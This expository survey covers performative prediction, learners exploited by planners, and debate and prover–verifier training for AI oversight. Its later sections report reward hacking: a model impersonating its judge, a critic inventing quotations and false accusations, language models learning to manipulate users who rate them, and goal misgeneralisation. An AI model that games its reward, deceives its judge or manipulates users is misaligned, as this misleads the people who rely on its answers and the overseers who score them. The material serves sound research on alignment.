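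The learner earned 0 in total, and no single action would have earned more over all 1,000 rounds, so its regret is zero. Swap regret is a stricter measure that compares the learner's total with what it could have earned by choosing a replacement for each action separately. If the learner had played Middle whenever it played Right, it would have earned 450 more. Deng and colleagues proved that a planner cannot beat the Stackelberg value in the long run against a learner whose average swap regret tends to zero. *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022) proves the converse: for any learner without this property, there is a game in which a planner can beat the Stackelberg value, though the planner may have an enormous number of actions in that game.

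When the learner has only two actions, low regret implies low swap regret, because replacing every play of one action with the other is the same as playing the other throughout. The planner's advantage also disappears in zero-sum games.

### What a planner can compute

In a zero-sum game, a planner can still collect an extra amount that becomes negligible per round. Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis (2024), in *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners*, calculated it exactly for replicator dynamics, a continuous-time rule that gives each action a weight proportional to e raised to η times its total payoff so far. Let cᵢ be what the planner would have earned in total if the learner had always played action i. If the learner has m actions and starts with equal weights, the planner's actual total is

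(1/η)[ln m − ln Σ e^(−ηcᵢ)]

This depends only on the totals, so the order of the planner's moves makes no difference. One fixed mixture of actions is therefore optimal, and standard convex optimisation can find it. Over a run of length T, the planner gains at most ln(m)/η more than T times the value of the game. With three actions and η = 0.1, this extra gain is at most about 11, however long the game lasts.

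Timing matters again if the learner updates only between rounds. In matching pennies, where the value is zero, the planner can alternate between its two actions. The learner plays both actions with equal probability in one round, then shifts towards the action that would have won, just as the planner switches. With η = 0.1, the planner earns about 50 over 1,000 rounds. A learner can limit both kinds of loss by using a smaller η in longer games. If η shrinks like 1/√T, the planner's total gain grows only like √T.

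In games that are not zero-sum, planning against a learner can be computationally hard. Deng and colleagues had reduced planning against mean-based learners to a control problem, in which the planner steers the learner's running totals, but they could not solve it in general. Assos and colleagues then studied a learner that best-responds to the whole history in each round. They proved that, unless P = NP, no algorithm can get within a fraction ε of the planner's best total in time polynomial in the size of the game, the number of rounds and 1/ε. Their proof shows that such an algorithm could be used to find Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start.

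The researchers point out two limits of this result. It concerns short games in which the best total is hard to distinguish from a total one unit lower, so it does not rule out a planner that gets close to the optimum on average in a long game. The learner in the proof also lacks a no-regret guarantee. In *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*, Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) later proved a hardness result for multiplicative weights, the round-by-round version of replicator dynamics, which has that guarantee. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time planner can be near-optimal against it.

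### What exploitation counts against

A learner can lose to a planner and still have a utility that it pursues. The learner in the 1,000-round game kept the same payoffs throughout and finished with zero regret. In the ultimatum game, each of the responder's small steps towards accepting is a better response to the proposer's current policy. These learners can therefore still be said to maximise utility in the weaker senses, but not to maximise their total payoff over a run in which the opponent reacts.

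Even that failure is hard to measure, because the planner's moves depend on how it expects the learner to play. Against the moves the planner actually made, playing Left for 500 rounds and then Middle would have earned the learner 550 instead of 0, but the planner would not have made those moves if it had expected the learner to switch so quickly. An opponent that looks ahead can also leave the learner better off. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary learner earned −1.54 against LOLA and −1.99 against another ordinary learner.

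The long-horizon standard is also very demanding. According to the hardness results, even a planner who knows the game and exactly how the learner behaves may be unable to compute its best plan. Failing to meet this standard is therefore weaker evidence against the utility model than an update that lowers the learner's own utility while the opponent stays fixed.

An observer can also mistake foresight for a different utility. A LOLA responder that turns down two dollars may seem to care about fairness, but its utility depends only on money. We can tell it apart from a responder that does dislike unfair offers by pairing each with a proposer that is fair only 10% of the time. If the dislike outweighs the two dollars, the responder that has it would still move towards rejecting. The LOLA responder with a look-ahead rate of 1 would move towards accepting, because its refusals would change the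 proposer's next step too little to make up for the lost money.

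## A predictor whose predictions change the outcome

A learner can affect its own later losses even when nobody else is learning. If a newspaper predicts a bank run, readers may withdraw their money and cause one. If a navigation app predicts a clear road, drivers may fill it. A learner can therefore get a low loss either by making forecasts that fit the data or by causing data that are easy to forecast. Ordinary gradient descent optimises only for the first, but small changes to the training set-up can make it optimise for the second as well.

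### A forecast that makes its event more likely

Suppose an event happens with probability q = 0.2 + 0.5p when the forecast is p. The outcome y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and the loss is (y − p)². Each retraining collects many outcomes under the current forecast and then picks the forecast that fits them best. Under squared error, that is the observed frequency, so retraining replaces p with 0.2 + 0.5p. Starting from 0, the forecasts are 0.2, 0.3, 0.35, ..., approaching 0.4. At p = 0.4 the event happens 40% of the time, so the forecast is accurate and retraining doesn't change it. The expected loss there is 0.24.

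A forecaster that allowed for its own influence would choose differently. The expected loss of a forecast p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.2 + 0.1p

which is lowest at p = 0. The loss there is 0.20, although the event then happens 20% of the time. The loss is the sum of the squared error of the forecast, (p − q)², and the unpredictability of the outcome, q(1 − q).

| Forecast p | Frequency q | Squared error | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
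|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 |

Forecasting 0 gives up some accuracy to make the event rarer and therefore easier to predict.

The slope of the loss with q held fixed is 2(p − q), or p − 0.4. The forecast's influence on q adds 0.5 − p, so the total slope is 0.1 everywhere. A learner that uses only the first term moves from 0 towards 0.4, and its real loss rises all the way, even though each retraining is a best response to the data it was given. At p = 0, for example, switching to 0.2 would cut the loss from 0.20 to 0.16 if the event still happened 20% of the time. But the new forecast raises the frequency to 30%, so the loss becomes 0.22.

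### Performative stability and performative optimality

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of such cases. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) traces the word "performative" to the philosophy of language. Let D(θ) be the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. The performative risk of θ is the model's average loss on D(θ). The model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model has a lower average loss on D(θ). In the example, the stable forecast is 0.4 and the optimal one is 0.

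Retraining converges to a single stable point under three conditions:

- The loss is strongly convex, with curvature of at least γ.
- The slope of the loss changes by at most β times any change in the parameters or the data.
- Moving the parameters by a distance d moves the data distribution by at most εd, where ε is less than γ/β. Perdomo and colleagues measure this movement by how much probability has to shift and how far.

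Each retraining then multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ. In the example, γ = β = 2 and ε = 0.5, so the distance halves each time, as in the sequence above.

If any of the conditions fails, retraining may not converge. For example, if an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below one half, no forecast is stable, and retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

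Perdomo and colleagues also bound the distance between a stable point and an optimal one by 2Lε/γ, where L limits how fast the loss can change with the data. In the example, the bound is 0.5 and the true distance is 0.4. They take the bound as a sign that retraining nearly minimises performative risk, which is fair when the influence ε is small. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) point out in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal when ε is not small. If q = 0.2 + 0.6p, for instance, the performative risk is 0.2 + 0.2p − 0.2p². Retraining still converges to p = 0.5, where the forecast equals q but the performative risk is at its highest.

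Neural networks do not meet the first condition because their losses are non-convex. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) reformulates the theory so that the data depend on the network's predictions rather than its parameters. The theory of hidden games takes a similar approach to players' strategies.

### When the influence is strong

The convergence theorem covers only cases where the model's influence on the data is weak. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) studies models that affect the data more than anything else does. One of his examples is a platform that predicts how long people will watch each video and gives videos with high predictions more prominence. If f is the prediction for a video, the average watch time is s + bf, where s is a stable part, such as the video's quality, and b is the strength of the feedback. With b = 1.5, retraining makes the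 predictions grow without limit.

Hardt shows that, for positive b, adding a penalty δf² to the squared error prevents this whenever δ is greater than b − 1. With δ = 1, the predictions settle at 2s. They rank the videos by quality, but the actual watch time is then 4s, twice the prediction.

The ranking can also fail if the feedback differs between videos. Suppose one video has a stable part of 1 and feedback of 0.8, and another has a stable part of 2 and feedback of 0.2. Without a penalty, their predictions settle at 5 and 2.5, so the worse video ranks higher.

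Hardt also shows how to work out the feedback from three successive models. In the forecasting example, the first three forecasts are 0, 0.2 and 0.3. The second change is half the first, so the feedback is 0.5, the stable part is 0.2, and one can go straight to the stable forecast of 0.4. The method is less useful when feedback is strong. For video watch time, b = 1.5 gives a stable prediction of −2s, which is impossible because watch time can't be negative.

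### Which training methods ignore influence

A stop-gradient makes machine-learning software treat a quantity as a constant when computing a gradient. Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, argue that training on observed outcomes has the same effect, even if nobody writes a stop-gradient into the code. By the time the program computes the gradient, the outcome is already recorded as 0 or 1, so the program can't differentiate it with respect to the prediction.

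The proofs cover proper scoring rules, which give an honest forecast the highest expected score as long as the forecast cannot affect the event. Negative squared error is an example. With the outcomes held fixed, the slope of the expected score is q(p) − p multiplied by a number that is normally positive, so the learner stops changing its forecast when q(p) = p, meaning that the event happens at the forecast rate. Treutlein and Hudson call this a fixed point, and for these rules it is the same as a performatively stable point.

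Small gradient steps reach some fixed points that full retraining does not. Suppose a traffic warning keeps drivers away, so that when the forecast probability of a jam is p, the actual probability is 0.9 − 1.5p, or 0 if that is negative. The fixed point is 0.36. Full retraining sets each new forecast to the probability that the previous forecast produced, and it ends up alternating between 0 and 0.9. Once the forecast is below 0.6, each gradient step of size 0.1 halves its distance to 0.36.

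Other methods compare the scores that different forecasts actually received, which include the effects of the forecasts on the outcome. A policy-gradient method samples forecasts and makes the ones with better scores more likely, without needing a model of how forecasts affect events. In the first example, a forecast of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.23 and a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25, so the method shifts towards 0.3 and eventually towards 0.

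| Training method | Where the forecast goes |
|---|---|
| Retraining, or small gradient steps, on recorded outcomes | 0.4 |
| Policy gradient on the score | 0 |
| Estimating the score of every forecast, then picking the best | 0 |
| Search over learning algorithms, judged by total loss | towards 0 |
| Prediction market of 100 equal traders, each allowing for its own influence | about 0.399 |

The market comes close to the fixed point because a trader with 1% of the weight can hardly influence the event, so the trader's best forecast is almost accurate.

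Treutlein and Hudson describe the difference between fixed points and the performative optimum as a game between two players. One chooses p to maximise the score given q, and the other chooses q to match the frequency that p produces. The Nash equilibria are exactly the fixed points. If the first player instead commits to p and counts on the second to adjust, it chooses the performative optimum. It is then anticipating how the world will respond, just as a look-ahead learner anticipates its opponent's next update where an ordinary learner only reacts.

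Regret is also lowest at the fixed point, because it compares forecasts on the outcomes that occurred. If the forecaster always says 0.4, no other constant forecast would have done better on those outcomes. If it always says 0, the event happens 20% of the time, and a forecast of 0.2 would have had a loss of 0.16 instead of 0.20. Always saying 0 therefore gives higher regret than always saying 0.4, even though its loss is lower.

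### Paying an expert for honest forecasts

Suppose the forecaster maximises its expected score, taking into account how its forecast affects the outcome. The classical theory doesn't show how to design a score that rewards such a forecaster for honesty, because it assumes that the forecaster can't influence the event. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) quotes a 1956 paper by McCarthy that makes this assumption explicitly.

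*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are situations with a single fixed point where some other forecast scores better. If the way forecasts influence events is drawn at random from a smooth distribution, the best forecast is almost never an interior fixed point, meaning one that gives every outcome a probability above zero. For squared error and two outcomes, the misreport is at most the strength of the influence times the forecast's distance from one half. In the first example, this limit is 0.25 and the misreport is 0.2.

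With two outcomes, a scoring rule can be chosen to make the misreport arbitrarily small. One such rule makes the penalty for a small error proportional to e^(50p). Under this rule, the best forecast in the example is 0.42, and the event then happens 41% of the time. But the penalty for the same small error is 148 times larger at 0.4 than at 0.3. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that any rule guaranteeing a small misreport must have penalties that vary greatly across probabilities, and they warn that an AI system trained with one might predict poorly where the penalties are small. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the misreport arbitrarily small.

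They also simulated 948 random worlds with five possible outcomes each. The average distance between the best forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.100, which is large enough to matter. But these worlds were toy models with linear influence, and they provide little evidence of how much influence real forecasters have.

An honest forecaster can reach different fixed points depending on where it starts. In Oesterheld and colleagues' bank-run example, a forecast of 10%, 60% or 90% comes true. Retraining from any forecast below 60% leads to 10%, and from any forecast above 60% to 90%. Two newspapers that start at 59% and 61% would both become perfectly accurate, but the second would see far more bank runs. Oesterheld and colleagues still prefer this to an expert that picks the fixed point with the best score, because the outcome then depends on the starting point, which at least serves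 no goal.

Other proposals change what the expert predicts or how the expert is paid. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) adds audits to the two-outcome case and finds a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) makes forecasters compete in a zero-sum game. It also notes that a forecast conditional on people's reaction is no longer performative, since the forecast affects the event only through that reaction.

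### Selection among learners

A stop-gradient inside each learner does not constrain a process that chooses between learners. Suppose one forecaster starts at 0.1 and stays there because its step size is zero, while another learns properly and reaches 0.4. Their losses are 0.21 and 0.24 respectively, so a search for the step size with the lowest loss would keep the first forecaster, even though it never learns.

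Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a learner's data that its own behaviour causes. They call an incentive to cause such a shift present if the shift would improve performance, and hidden if the learner would not learn to exploit it even with unlimited capacity and training. A change in the training method can reveal a hidden incentive.

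The outer loop was population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% of learners with copies of learners from the best 20%, then randomly perturbs every learner's training settings. The copies include the learners' parameters, so the loop can select directly for behaviour that shifts the data.

The first test was a prediction problem with two random targets that both average zero. Predicting zero for both is correct, but predicting more than 0.5 for one target removes the noise from the other at the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current squared error, and it reduces the total error over the two steps if the variance of the removed noise is greater than this increase.

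In the second test, an agent played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns 0.5 more in the current round, but an agent that always defects earns −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The researchers trained the agents only on the current reward, so they intended the agents to defect.

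Learners almost never exploited the shift in either test without the outer loop, but they often did with it, especially in large populations and when selection was frequent. This is partly because selection depends on results over several steps, whereas each gradient depends on only one. But cooperation appeared even when selection happened after every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that an agent that cooperates now probably also cooperated just before, so it tends to be receiving the benefit when the loop measures its reward.

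They found support for this in Q-learning, which estimates the reward of each action, without an outer loop. If past moves were evenly mixed, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But the agent mostly repeats itself, so each action mostly follows the same action, which brings the two estimates closer together. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. Setting an agent's horizon to one step therefore doesn't guarantee that it will act only for immediate reward.

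The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. The benefit of a learner's cooperation then goes to the next learner in that copy, so selection doesn't favour the one that cooperated. This returned behaviour in both tests to nearly normal, though with ten learners and selection at every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

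The remedy failed in a simulated news recommender, where showing an article increased users' interest in similar ones and users who disliked what they saw came back less often. Population-based training improved the recommender's accuracy faster, but it also sped up changes in users' interests and in the mix of users. Compared with equally accurate recommenders trained without it, those trained with it caused more change when accuracy was above 60% and less when it was below. The researchers built the influence into the simulation, so the experiment shows only that selection can make a learner exploit influence that already exists.

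In these experiments, the utility model fits the selection loop better than it fits the individual learner. Each learner's gradient steps don't account for how its predictions affect the outcome, but the loop keeps the learners that have benefited from that effect.

### Deployed recommenders and language models

Real recommenders learn from data that depend on what they show. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied a randomised experiment on a large short-video platform. From 1 to 5 a.m., the platform tried to discourage use by promoting videos in which celebrities told people to go to sleep. Late-night use rose by 14.75% and overall use by 2.18%, and the increase lasted for weeks after the campaign ended.

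Luo and colleagues think the recommender had been showing some users too few celebrity videos, and so had little evidence that these users liked them. The campaign supplied that evidence, and the recommender changed its recommendations. On this account, data the recommender would not have collected itself moved it away from something like a poor stable point. The experiment supports the feedback loop between recommendations and data. But the platform chose the intervention, so the experiment gives no evidence that the recommender selected videos in order to change its users.

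A recommender could acquire a longer planning horizon if its targets are long-term. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) considers systems that pick each item greedily but score it by a long-term measure, such as a user's activity over the following weeks. Repeatedly deploying and retraining such a system should bring its behaviour closer to that of an agent that plans over that whole period. The paper attributes this claim to conversations with practitioners and says nobody has yet studied how far it happens in practice.

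*Evolutionary Prediction Games* (2025) models the departure of dissatisfied users as natural selection. Groups of users grow or shrink depending on how accurate the system's predictions are for them, and the developers then retrain the system on the users who remain. The groups are the players in this game, and the learner only minimises its loss on the current population.

Language models can also shape their later training data when developers train new versions on text that earlier ones wrote. In the simplest case, 10% of the data in each round is real and the model fits its data exactly. Each round then removes a tenth of the remaining gap between the model and the real data, so the influence of the first model fades. Hardt's analysis covers mixtures of this kind. The case is harder if people choose which outputs to keep and the outputs change what people like. *Self-Consuming Generative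 Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) sets out to model this loop.

The closest language-model test of exploited influence is *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), which reports that manipulative behaviour emerged when models were trained repeatedly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This fits Treutlein and Hudson's distinction, because users rate an output after reading it, so training favours outputs that win approval, including by manipulating the user. The paper attributes the problem more to the imperfect feedback than to the training algorithm, and predicts that stronger optimisers will make manipulation more effective. Whether the trained model has manipulation as a goal is a separate question.

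Selection loops like the one Krueger and colleagues tested are also used to train language models. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a loop that copies and mutates training configurations according to the fitness of the resulting models. The learning rate it selects rises early in training and then falls. Such a loop could reveal an incentive to shift the data only if the fitness score came from people or data that the models had already influenced.

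## Debate training and the goals of the trained model

A language model trained on users' ratings can raise its score by misleading them. Some researchers hope to prevent this with debate training, which adds a second model that is rewarded for persuading a judge that the first one is wrong. They argue that honest answers win in equilibrium. But an equilibrium is a property of the game, and a developer also needs to know whether training reaches it and what the trained model will do when nobody is scoring its answers.

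### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a game in which two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge then decides which agent gave the most true, useful information. The game is zero-sum, and each agent's utility is its probability of winning.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the passport for Bali won't arrive in time, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bob wins. The judge hears only one of a vast number of possible lines of argument, but it is evidence about the rest because two strong opponents chose it.

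The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both agents tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium. They regard the claim as an empirical question about human judges.

"AI safety via debate" proves that debate with optimal play can settle any problem in PSPACE when the judge is idealised as a program that can only make quick checks. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. For example, Alice might claim to know how many primes there are below 2¹⁰⁰. She also has to state the count for each half of the range, and Bob picks a half where he thinks she is lying. They repeat this with the half he picked, and after about 100 steps they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The theorem puts no limit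 on the agents' computing power, and it concerns optimal play, not training.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a network that saw only a few pixels. An honest debater and a liar, who both saw the whole image, took turns choosing which pixels to reveal. The table shows how often the judge reached the right answer.

| Pixels revealed | Random pixels | Debate, liar can change its claim | Debate, liar commits to one claim |
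|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

Each debater chose its pixels by running 10,000 simulated continuations per move, with full access to the judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence that honesty has an advantage under near-optimal play in this game. Because neither debater was a trained network, it is no evidence about what gradient descent would find.

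### Prover–verifier games

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) introduced a related game in which a prover sends a solution and a verifier decides whether to accept it. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), the basic idea is to design the game so that its equilibria correspond to valid proof systems, in which the verifier accepts correct solutions and can't be fooled into accepting incorrect ones.

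*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) adapts this to language models. The prover is told either to give correct solutions or to be "sneaky" and give incorrect ones that look right. Any solution that fits its role must receive a higher reward than any that doesn't, and among solutions that fit, the reward must rise with the verifier's score. If scores lie between 0 and 1, a reward of 1 plus the score for solutions that fit and 0 for the others would meet both conditions.

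The goal is a Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier leads, as the planner does with a learner, and the prover best-responds. According to the paper, there is no formal guarantee of finding such an equilibrium efficiently when the players are neural networks.

### From an equilibrium to a training result

Irving and colleagues list as a separate hope that training will work. They know of no theory explaining why self-play should converge stably to optimal play, and they describe a cycle that could prevent it. Both agents learn to be honest, then forget how to expose lies because nobody is lying. One of them then goes back to lying and wins for a while. The convergence theorem for wide two-layer networks does not cover debating language models.

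Such a cycle can be hard to notice. In self-play, one set of weights usually plays both roles. Suppose a model has two parameters, and a debater with small parameters a beats a debater with small parameters b with probability

½ + a₁b₂ − a₂b₁

If both debaters use the same parameters θ, each wins half the time, whatever θ is. But the gradient of each role's winning probability with respect to its own parameters is (θ₂, −θ₁), which is perpendicular to θ. Training therefore moves the weights around the origin in a circle or an outward spiral, as in the game xy. Each version beats the previous one, but the win rate in self-play stays at one half. An agent that controlled the weights and wanted to maximise total reward would be indifferent between values of θ, because the two roles' rewards always add up to the same amount.

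Irving and colleagues suggest letting each debater see the other's internal activations, which would make lies easier to expose. They add that training should treat those activations as constants. Otherwise, a debater with foresight might learn to adjust its own activations to change its opponent's moves.

Training may also miss strategies that the equilibrium accounts for, because reinforcement learning compares only the actions that the model tries. If a debater produces the winning refutation once in 10,000 attempts, there is about a 90% chance that it won't appear in any of 1,000 debates. Training would then not discourage lying, even though lying is not an equilibrium.

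### Computing power and the prover–estimator game

The original proposal also assumed that an honest debater could simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which the honest debater needs only a polynomial number of steps, even if the dishonest one uses exponentially many. In exchange, the debaters have to write out their whole argument in a form that a human could check.

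Short debates that examine only part of an argument have a different weakness, called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose a large number is the product of two unknown primes. Both debaters can quickly check that it isn't prime, but neither can find its factors. Alice can claim that it is prime, split the possible factors into intervals, and say that no interval contains one. Bob knows that one of her claims is false but can't tell which, so he loses.

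*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, answers the question and breaks her argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each one. Alice then chooses a subclaim to examine further and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She gains if Bob's next estimates, or a human's judgement in the last round, show she was right. In the factoring example, Bob can give each interval the same small chance of containing a factor. Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, so she can gain little from his errors.

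The guarantee depends on how sensitive the argument is to mistakes. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. If two thirds of a set of studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has ρ = 4. A proof with 100 steps that must all be correct has ρ = 100.

Suppose Alice can answer every subclaim, her argument is ρ-stable, and the debate has d rounds of decomposition before the human check. If she is honest, she earns on average at least

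1/ρ^(d+1)

against any estimator. Conversely, for every prover there is an estimator that limits its average payoff to this amount times the share of questions it answers correctly, plus a small error η.

With ρ = 4 and one round of decomposition, if Bob's first estimate is off by 0.5, he gains about 0.03 from the error at first but loses at least 0.125 in the later rounds, where the stakes are higher. An honest Alice earns at least 0.0625, while an Alice who answers 90% of questions correctly earns at most about 0.056, plus η. This difference is enough for an equilibrium argument, but a training run has to detect it in noisy payoffs, and the payoffs shrink as debates get deeper. With three rounds, an honest Alice's guaranteed payoff is only 0.004.

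Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that Alice is almost always right at any approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she leads. They assume but do not prove that a training method will reach such an equilibrium. Their proof does use gradient descent, but only to show that a good Bob exists. It starts from uniform estimates and takes a gradient step whenever Alice could tell the estimates from the truth. Zinkevich's regret bound limits the number of steps. Each step requires the true answers, and the researchers acknowledge that this algorithm "cannot be run".

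Bob also needs more computing power than Alice. Leaving out other factors, the amount he needs grows with q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in each round. This expression equals 128 for two subclaims and about 11 billion for ten. The current version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint, caused by how that preprint defined stability.

For practical training, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that Alice learns from debates against a near-best response. They also suggest using Alice's average payoff to check whether training has worked. This check is reliable only if Bob is close to a best response, because a dishonest Alice can earn a high payoff against a weak Bob.

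These assumptions matter for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) outlines one for a system trained by debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see their protocol as a contribution to the theoretical side of this argument and say that many holes remain. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more broadly because they tend to justify a system after its developers have built it, whereas engineers in safety-critical industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The criticism applies to debate because convergence depends on the particular training run, so developers need to look for evidence of it during the run.

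### Training debaters against a weaker judge

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, tested whether debate helps during reinforcement learning. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics problems, with a smaller, fixed model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the baseline, the trained model, again called Alice, writes a solution, the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct, and Alice's reward r is the share of votes in her favour. In the debate version, the same model also plays Bob, who writes a short critique before the vote and receives a reward of 1 − r. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure accuracy in these runs.

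The baseline reached a peak accuracy of 72.6% on held-out problems, and debate reached 74.7%. A model rewarded directly for right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. The difference was larger later in training, when the baseline's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, a sign of reward hacking in which the model was exploiting the judge's mistakes. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. This stability is probably more useful than the higher peak, because a developer without an answer key can't see when to stop training.

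The baseline model used crude tricks. By 30% of the way through training, its text impersonated the judge or the critic in about 90% of cases, and by 60% it did so in nearly all. The judge's responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Late in debate training, Alice still took shortcuts but did not show these habits.

The researchers also looked for signs of convergence by pairing each version of Alice with slightly earlier and later versions of Bob. Alice improved for about the first 40% of training and Bob for about the first 25%. Neither improved consistently after that, and there were no clear cycles. In the two-parameter game above, later versions would keep beating slightly earlier ones indefinitely, so the results count against that kind of cycle. But they don't rule out a better strategy that neither player ever tried.

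Even if training did settle, Bob, the critic, did not become honest. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions, and early in training he often conceded. By the end he rarely did, instead finding fault with skipped steps or the wording of the problem. When the judge was weakened further, Bob invented quotations and falsely accused Alice of misreading the question. In that setting, a rebuttal from Alice helped the judge, though her rebuttals became accusatory and full of capital letters.

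In early runs without word limits, Bob won almost every debate by writing at length, because the judge favoured long critiques. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless something restrains them, and they used limits of up to 150 words. These limits also prevent a critic from explaining subtle errors, which seriously qualifies the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. In a separate test, they trained Bob with the right answers. He learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but was slow to learn to convince the judge of the truth.

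The evidence from other experiments is mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained debaters on mathematics with a weaker judge. Accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections, and reward hacking got worse. Kenton and colleagues think the model in that study could already solve most of the problems and the researchers limited its reasoning to compensate.

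Results with AI judges may not carry over to people, as the title of *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) suggests. The debaters in that paper also play a different game from the one proposed in 2018. Their instructions assign each debater a side and forbid it to concede, while the original game let both agents choose the same answer and required neither to lie.

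### Reward as reinforcement

During training, each role has a clear utility, the reward that determines its updates. After training, the model is a fixed function from text to text, and usually nobody computes a reward for its answers. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that shaping a model with reward does not by itself make reward the model's goal.

The simplest update rule in reinforcement learning shows how this is possible. If the model takes an action and gets reward R, its parameters change by

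Δθ = ηR∇log π

where π is the probability that the model gave to that action. A large reward makes the action much more likely in similar situations. The reward is a number in the program that changes the weights. The model doesn't need to receive it as an input or have any concept of it.

The critic, Bob, fits this account. It learned to stop conceding whether its prompt asked for honest confirmation or for the strongest case against Alice, because the reward determined which behaviour training reinforced. We can't tell from this whether Bob was thinking about how to win or had simply acquired a habit of finding fault.

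### An agent that ran past the coin

CoinRun is a video game in which an agent runs and jumps through a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. Langosco and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far end, and the agents learned to run to the end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents could run past it to the end. This is an example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a model keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them for something its designers did not intend.

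The reward could not have prevented this, because reaching the coin and reaching the end were the same event in every training level. An agent that pursued the coin and one that pursued the end would have earned the same reward on every run, and longer training on the same levels would not have favoured either. What the agent learned depended on other things, such as its initial weights and which features were easy to detect. Harris (2020) discusses this gap between the loss and the solution gradient descent finds. The gap also occurs in supervised learning. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites a pneumonia classifier that learned to recognise which hospital had taken an X-ray instead of signs of the disease.

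The CoinRun result is strong evidence that a trained agent need not pursue its reward, but weaker evidence that it pursues something else. The agent might have had the goal of reaching the end of the level, but a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles would produce the same behaviour. To distinguish them, we could test the agent on levels where it has to go left to reach the end.

An influence diagram can help separate the utilities involved. It is a graph of chance events, decisions and utilities, with arrows showing what each depends on. Everitt and colleagues (2019) used such diagrams to treat supervised learning as a decision. In a simple version, the input and the target are chance events, the prediction is the decision, and the utility is the negative loss, which depends on the prediction and the target. The prediction depends on the input, but no arrow runs from the prediction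 to the target, so the decision maker can't lower its loss by changing the target. Adding that arrow gives a predictor whose predictions influence the target.

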